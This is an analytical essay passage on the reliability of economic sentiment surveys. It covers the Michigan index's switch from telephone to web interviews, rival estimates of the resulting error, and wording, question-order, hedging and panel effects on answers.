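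Partisan swings can move the national average somewhat because they do not fully cancel out. Between 2024 and 2025, the share saying crime had risen fell by 36 points among Republicans and rose by 17 among Democrats. About 43% of Americans call themselves independents. If the rest divide evenly between the parties, the partisan swings together lowered the national figure by about 5 points, and the 19-point fall among independents lowered it by another 8. The total is close to the 15-point fall that Gallup recorded, and more than half of it came from independents. A year later, 46% of all adults said crime had risen, a larger share than in either party, so the share must have been highest among independents.

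Hsu similarly argues that partisans do not dominate Michigan's consumer sentiment index, because the national figure has followed the same path over the years as the figure for independents alone. The two match partly because independents are a large part of the sample, and they match more closely in trend than in level. In May 2026, independents were 4 points below the national figure. The balance between the parties also depends on how many respondents call themselves Republicans, a share that has fallen since early 2025.

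Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, draws the opposite conclusion. He calls the index "just a political survey" that measures how Democrats feel, because independents' answers closely follow those of Democrats. But in 2022 independents' answers were closer to Republicans' than to Democrats', and Hsu finds that independents lean slightly towards whichever party is out of power. Hassett also said that Democrats scored well above 100 when inflation peaked under Biden, but they scored 66.4.

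The president's supporters have become gloomier too. Sahm finds that sentiment fell among both Democrats and Republicans as petrol prices rose by almost half in the spring of 2026, and that Republican sentiment was by then below its low point of 2020, the first year of the pandemic. In the monthly Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2026) of registered voters, the share of Republicans who said the country was on the right track fell from 74% in January 2026 to 59% in October and 56% in November. The share of Democrats who said so was 15%, 13% and 21% in the same months. *U.S. Satisfaction Drops to 18% as Republicans' Mood Sours* (Brenan, 2026) reports that 18% of all Americans were satisfied with the way things were going at the end of November, after a further drop among Republicans since the midterm elections. Most of the Republican decline in the Harris polls came before the midterms, so disappointment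 with the results cannot explain most of it.

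## Tests of the survey methods themselves

The Michigan sentiment index fell to its record low of 44.8 in May 2026, less than two years after the university finished moving its survey from the telephone to the web. If people give gloomier answers on a web form than they do to an interviewer, part of the sentiment gap comes from the survey method.

### From the telephone to the web

The University of Michigan used to find survey respondents by dialing mobile numbers at random. By 2024, one completed interview took more than 90 calls and over three hours of an interviewer's time, according to *Methodological Improvements Begin with April 2024 Preliminary Release* (Hsu, 2024). The university now draws addresses at random and invites people to answer online. Web interviews made up a quarter of the sample in April 2024, half in May, three-quarters in June and all of it from July.

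Hsu gives three reasons why answers might differ between telephone and web surveys. People may give more cheerful answers to a friendly interviewer. On a web page, they can see all the options and may choose the middle one more often. The two methods also miss different people, since telephone surveys leave out those without a mobile phone and web surveys leave out those without internet access.

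Michigan had run an experimental web survey alongside the official one since 2017, so it could compare the two. The two versions of the index had a correlation of 0.97, which is high, but a correlation is unaffected by a constant difference in level. If the web index were always ten points lower, the correlation would still be 1. A correlation of 0.97 also leaves room for some monthly disagreement. If the index typically strays 15 points from its average, the typical discrepancy could be 15 × √(1 − 0.97²), or 3.6 points.

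### Was May 2026 a record low?

In her July 2026 report, Hsu compares web readings only with other web readings. The previous low, in June 2022, was 50.0 by telephone and 46.3 on the web. The May 2026 reading was lower than both, so the switch from telephone to web did not cause the record low.

The web survey had a much smaller sample in 2022, so the 1.5-point difference between the two lows could easily be due to chance. It is safer to treat them as equal.

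Hsu also has evidence that the web sample represents the population better. Between 2015 and March 2024, the share of telephone respondents from counties that reliably vote Democratic exceeded the share from reliably Republican counties by 22 points on average. The difference is 8 to 10 points in the population, and the web sample comes close to that. Since supporters of the president's party are more cheerful, the telephone sample probably made the country look a little too happy under Biden. Some of the drop in 2024 may therefore come from removing this bias.

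### Larger estimates of the error

In October 2024 the economists Ryan Cummings and Ernie Tedeschi estimated a larger effect. They found that the switch to web interviews had lowered the index by 8.9 points, or more than 11%, as Econbrowser's *Why So Glum?* (2024) reports. Their estimate used the three months in which Michigan interviewed by both methods, and measured how much lower the web respondents scored. They had to separate the effect of the method from the effect of age, because older people are gloomier and were more likely to be in the web group. People aged 65 and over had a 52% chance of being in that group, more than twice the chance of those aged 18 to 24.

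They checked the result against Morning Consult's index, which asks the same five questions and has been conducted online since it began in 2018. Tedeschi told Axios that other consumer surveys showed nothing like Michigan's drop in the spring of 2024 (Axios, *Why one measure of consumer sentiment looks lower than the others*, 2024). John Leer's *UMich Transition to Online Surveys Breaks Time Series, Challenging Interpretation* gives Michigan's own estimate of the effect as 6.6 points. Leer has an interest in the dispute because he is chief economist at Morning Consult, which sells a rival index, but the calculation is not his.

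Menzie Chinn, the economist who writes Econbrowser, then tested how much of the sentiment gap the change of survey method explains. He fitted a model of sentiment to data from 2016 to March 2024, used it to predict the next seven months, and compared the prediction with both the official and the adjusted index. He found that the change accounted for "possibly less than half" of the gap.

The Chicago Fed's *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending* (2026) gives the largest estimate. It combines the Michigan index with five other series: the Conference Board's index, two daily consumer polls (Morning Consult and Rasmussen), the San Francisco index of economic news, and a Goldman Sachs index of economic talk on social media. Its model assumes that all six reflect one underlying mood, but lets the Michigan index drift away from the others. The paper defines measurement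 error as the part of this drift that is persistent and specific to the Michigan index.

The model did not include the date when Michigan changed its method, but the estimated error still turned sharply negative in early 2024. It was near zero in the months before the switch, about −10 points just after it, and −25 to −30 points by the spring of 2026.

### Why the estimates differ

The last column of the table adds each estimate to the May 2026 reading, for comparison with the telephone low of 50.0 in June 2022.

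| Estimate from | What it compares | Michigan index too low by | May 2026 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | Web and telephone surveys in June 2022 | 3.7 points | 48.5 |
| Michigan, as cited by Leer | Web and telephone surveys before the switch | 6.6 | 51.4 |
| Cummings and Tedeschi | Web and telephone respondents, April to June 2024 | 8.9 | 53.7 |
| Chicago Fed | The Michigan index and five other series, spring 2026 | 25 to 30 | 70 to 75 |

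The first three rows are estimates of the effect of the interview method. They differ by about five points, which is not much given the small samples and different months. The Chicago Fed's figure measures the whole current gap between Michigan and other indexes. That gap includes the effect of the method, any change in who answers, and any real unhappiness that Michigan's questions capture and the other series do not.

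The Chicago Fed's economists doubt that online polling alone can be responsible, since nearly all the other polls are online too. A Pew Research Center experiment that began in July 2014 supports their view. Pew randomly assigned 3,003 people to answer the same 60 questions by telephone or online. The two groups' answers differed by 5.5 percentage points on average and by 18 at most.

Michigan's formula converts these figures into index points. If 5.5% of respondents moved from a favourable to an unfavourable reply on each of the five questions, every score would drop by 11 and the index by 55 / 6.7558, or 8.1 points. If they moved only to a neutral reply, the index would drop by 4.1 points. An ordinary effect of the interview method is thus enough to produce the estimates of 4 to 9 points. The index would drop by 25 to 30 points only if 17% to 20% of respondents moved from a favourable to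 an unfavourable reply on every question, about as many as on the most affected question in Pew's experiment.

The party makeup of the sample has also changed since 2024. In *Consumer Sentiment Isn't Politics, but Politics Is Reshaping It*, Sahm calculates that the index would be 7 points higher if the sample had kept its party shares from early 2024. She dates the fall in Republican respondents to the move online. Hsu dates it to March 2025, after the change of president, and finds the same Republican shares in the older web data as in the telephone data. Gallup also recorded a national shift away from the Republicans in 2025. If Hsu is right, the sample changed because the country did, and restoring the earlier party shares would introduce an error.

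Leer (2026), in *Why Michigan Is Wrong*, put the gap between the Morning Consult and Michigan polls at 22 points in January. The Chicago Fed's estimate of 25 to 30 points is hardly independent confirmation, because Morning Consult accounts for 93% of the movement in its composite index and the Michigan index for 2.3%. The composite is close to being Morning Consult's poll on Michigan's scale. Leer also stresses that Morning Consult did 140,594 interviews in about five weeks while Michigan did 900 to 1,000. A larger sample reduces random error, but random error could not have kept the two polls 20 points apart for months.

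Other comparisons are more favorable to the Michigan survey. Econbrowser's *Sentiment Declines as Inflation Expectations Rise* (2026) put three indexes on a common scale, based on how far each was from its average between 2021 and early 2025. With Cummings and Tedeschi's correction, the Michigan index lay between the Conference Board's and Gallup's, so one of those two had fallen further than Michigan's relative to its own recent past. Gallup's index is not among the Chicago Fed's six series.

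The most defensible reading is that the change of method caused 4 to 9 points of the difference and the rest is unexplained disagreement between polls. The change would then account for between a tenth and a quarter of the 34-point fall since January 2024 that models based on prices could not explain.

### What the choice of index does to forecasts

Economists follow consumer sentiment partly because it used to help predict spending. The correlation between the Michigan index and yearly growth in inflation-adjusted consumer spending averaged 0.69 before 2020, but it is close to zero over the latest ten years.

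Chicago Fed economists used data up to April 2026 to forecast spending growth in the year to October. They ran two versions of a model that included past growth in spending and income, share prices and bond yields. The forecast was 1.3% when they added the Michigan index and 2.0% when they added the composite index, the latter close to the 2.1% growth in the year to April.

The result is not yet clear. Inflation-adjusted spending rose by 0.1% in September and was flat in October, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis release *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). Taken alone, those two months fit the gloomier forecast better. But both forecasts were for the whole year, and Bramwell (2026) notes in *U.S. Consumers Press Pause After Strong Spending Last Quarter* that spending had surged earlier in the year.

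One month's result would be weak evidence anyway. When the economists reran their forecasts for the period since April 2022, using only the data available at each date, the composite mostly did better than the Michigan index. But for most of that time a model with no sentiment measure did better than both, and the composite has beaten it only since late 2025.

A sentiment index that predicts spending well may not be a better measure of what people think. Households can be unhappy with the economy and keep spending, as Americans and Europeans roughly appear to have done since 2022. An index that economists chose because it follows spending would hide their unhappiness.

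### Michigan's defence

The University of Michigan had already answered Cummings and Tedeschi in *U-M consumer sentiment surveys remain robust measurement of economic behavior* (November 2024), where Hsu calls the differences between the methods minor. She explains that the university publishes the data unadjusted because the effect varies by question and no single correction would suit every user. Researchers can make their own adjustments using the individual interviews that Michigan publishes from the months when it used both methods.

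Hsu's report of July 2026 appeared a month after the Chicago Fed's but does not mention it. Neither do the titles of the special reports that the University of Michigan listed in October. Her comparison shows that the web survey measured much the same thing as the telephone survey up to 2024. It cannot show why the Michigan and Morning Consult results have moved apart since then, because the telephone survey is no longer running for comparison.

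### Errors in estimating percentages

The interview method affects how positively people answer. Errors also arise when a survey asks for a percentage, because people have to turn a vague impression into a number. They usually overestimate the size of small groups and underestimate that of large ones.

David Landy, Brian Guay and Tyler Marghetis explain this as hedging towards a middle value, and they have a rule for it that works on the scale of log-odds. The odds of a share p are p / (1 − p), so a share of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. The rule is

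log-odds of the estimate = w × log-odds of the true share + (1 − w) × log-odds of the middle value

The weight w is 1 for someone who knows the answer and 0 for someone who has no idea. If w is one half and the middle value is 50%, which has log-odds of zero, the rule halves the log-odds of the true share. This is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A true share of 1% has log-odds of ln(1/99) = −4.60. Half of that is −2.30, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 10, or a share of 9%.

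| True share | Estimate under the rule |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 30% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 75% |

Under this rule, someone who guesses that 9% of the population belongs to a group that really makes up 1% may have a fairly good idea that the group is small but hedge their guess upward, which makes them look badly misinformed.

The rule explains why people misjudge levels, but it cannot by itself explain why they think a falling rate has risen. Under the same assumptions, people would estimate the extreme poverty rate at 39% in 1997 and 24% in 2017, when it was really 29.5% and 9.1%. They would underestimate the fall, but the closest of Gapminder's options would still be "almost halved", not the "almost doubled" that most people chose.

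People can report a trend in the wrong direction if they hedge more about one date than the other. Suppose a share fell from 20% to 15%, and someone remembers the old figure exactly but hedges about the new one, putting it at 30%. They would report a rise. But this requires people to know the past better than the present, which is rarely plausible.

The rule also fails for some levels. South Koreans guessed that 25% of their compatriots would call themselves happy, when 90% did. Hedging towards 50% would have given 75%. With a weight of one half, a guess of 25% would require a middle value of about 1%, which is a very gloomy belief rather than a neutral starting point. The same problem arises with the quiz question on girls' schooling, where the correct answer was 60% and most people chose 20%.

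Palermo, Loreto and Cimini (2026), in *Beyond the Wisdom of the Crowd*, offer a rival explanation of why people overestimate the size of small groups. In their model, everyone reports honestly and without bias but learns about society only through friends and friends of friends.

An invented example shows how this distorts perceptions. A town has 900 believers and 100 atheists, and each person has 10 friends of their own kind. Another 1,800 friendships between the two groups give each atheist 18 believing friends and each believer 2 atheist friends. Each atheist therefore has 28 friends and each believer 12, so an atheist's views reach more people. Adding up everyone's friends gives 13,600, and atheists account for 2,800 of these, or 21%, although they make up only 10% of the town. In the model, people come to believe that 21% of the town is atheist.

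Palermo and colleagues compared their model with surveys in Germany, the United States and South Korea. It predicted people's estimates better than asking about their immediate friends did, but only about 100 people answered in each country, so this is a modest test. The two explanations also differ on what a wrong estimate means. If people hedge, the error arises when they answer, whereas if they hear more from some groups than from others, they hold a false belief. Neither explains why people would see decline, unless the pattern of friendships changes.

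### Wording and the middle option

Small differences in wording can change survey answers substantially. Americans are much more willing to increase spending on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare". Pollsters have found this many times by giving each version of the question to a random half of a sample.

Michigan's question about the next five years may have a similar problem. Few countries go five years without a bad period, so a well-informed person could doubt that there will be "continuous good times" even when the economy is healthy. The index's level is therefore a poor guide to how pessimistic people are. Changes in the index are more informative because Michigan has kept the wording the same.

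Keeping a question's wording the same does not guarantee a comparable trend when the interview method changes. Michigan also asks people how they expect their income to change. Between 2017 and 2024, the share who answered "stay the same" ranged from 22% to 29% by telephone and from 18% to 62% on the web. The correlation between the two series was 0.14, and Hsu advises users to interpret the periods before and after the switch from telephone to web separately. The method changed the apparent trend as well as the level, on a question that has the same form as Gallup's question on crime (up, down or the same).

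### Question order

An earlier question can bring to mind something that affects the next answer. Pew tested this in December 2008 on its question about satisfaction with the country. Among people who had just been asked whether they approved of President George W. Bush, 88% said they were dissatisfied with the country, compared with 78% of those who had not.

Ten points is about the size of the jump in dissatisfaction that Pew recorded in 2018 and 2019, when it moved from telephone to web. A pollster who always asks the questions in the same order can still measure a trend, but the effect of asking about an unpopular president may appear and disappear as presidents change. This is why it matters that Michigan asks about party last.

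### Vague periods

Mastroianni and Gilbert compared moral-decline questions that covered longer and shorter periods, but the questions also differed in subject, wording and year, so the comparison was not an experiment.

A proper test would ask random groups the same question about crime over different periods, such as one year, five years and no stated period. If all three groups gave the same answers, people would be reporting a general impression and ignoring the period. The test would need a larger sample than most polls have, because an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference requires about 1,570 people in each group. Splitting an ordinary sample of 1,000 in half gives a margin of error of about 6 points on the difference between the halves, so a typical wording effect could go unnoticed.

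### Online panels

Michigan's web respondents come from a random sample of addresses. Many other online polls use panels of volunteers who earn a small reward for each survey, and these polls can err in the opposite direction.

The University of Florida runs a monthly sentiment survey with the same scale as Michigan's. From 2020 it interviewed half of its sample by telephone and took the other half from a commercial panel. In November 2025 the 303 telephone respondents scored 72.5 and the 265 panel members scored 81.8, according to the University of Florida's *Methodological challenges prompt reassessment of Florida consumer sentiment trends* (2025). This is the opposite of the pattern in Michigan's survey, where web respondents had been gloomier than telephone respondents.

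The university suspects that some panel members rushed through the survey to collect the reward. The favourable reply was always option 1, so anyone who clicked the first option every time would get the maximum score of 150. If the rest of the panel had averaged 72.5, like the telephone respondents, 12% of the panel clicking this way would have been enough to raise the average to 81.8. The university could not identify the careless answers, so it dropped the panel and now advises users to rely on the telephone figures. Reversing the order of the options for a random half of the panel would have tested this explanation directly.

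For years Florida's researchers could plausibly attribute their high readings to a state economy stronger than the nation's. The error also bears on the dispute over the Michigan index. A constant share of careless respondents does little harm to a trend, but a growing share would push an online index up over time. If economists used that index as a yardstick, a sound survey would appear to fall further and further below it. There is no evidence that Morning Consult's poll has this fault, but agreement with it does not prove that the Michigan index is wrong.
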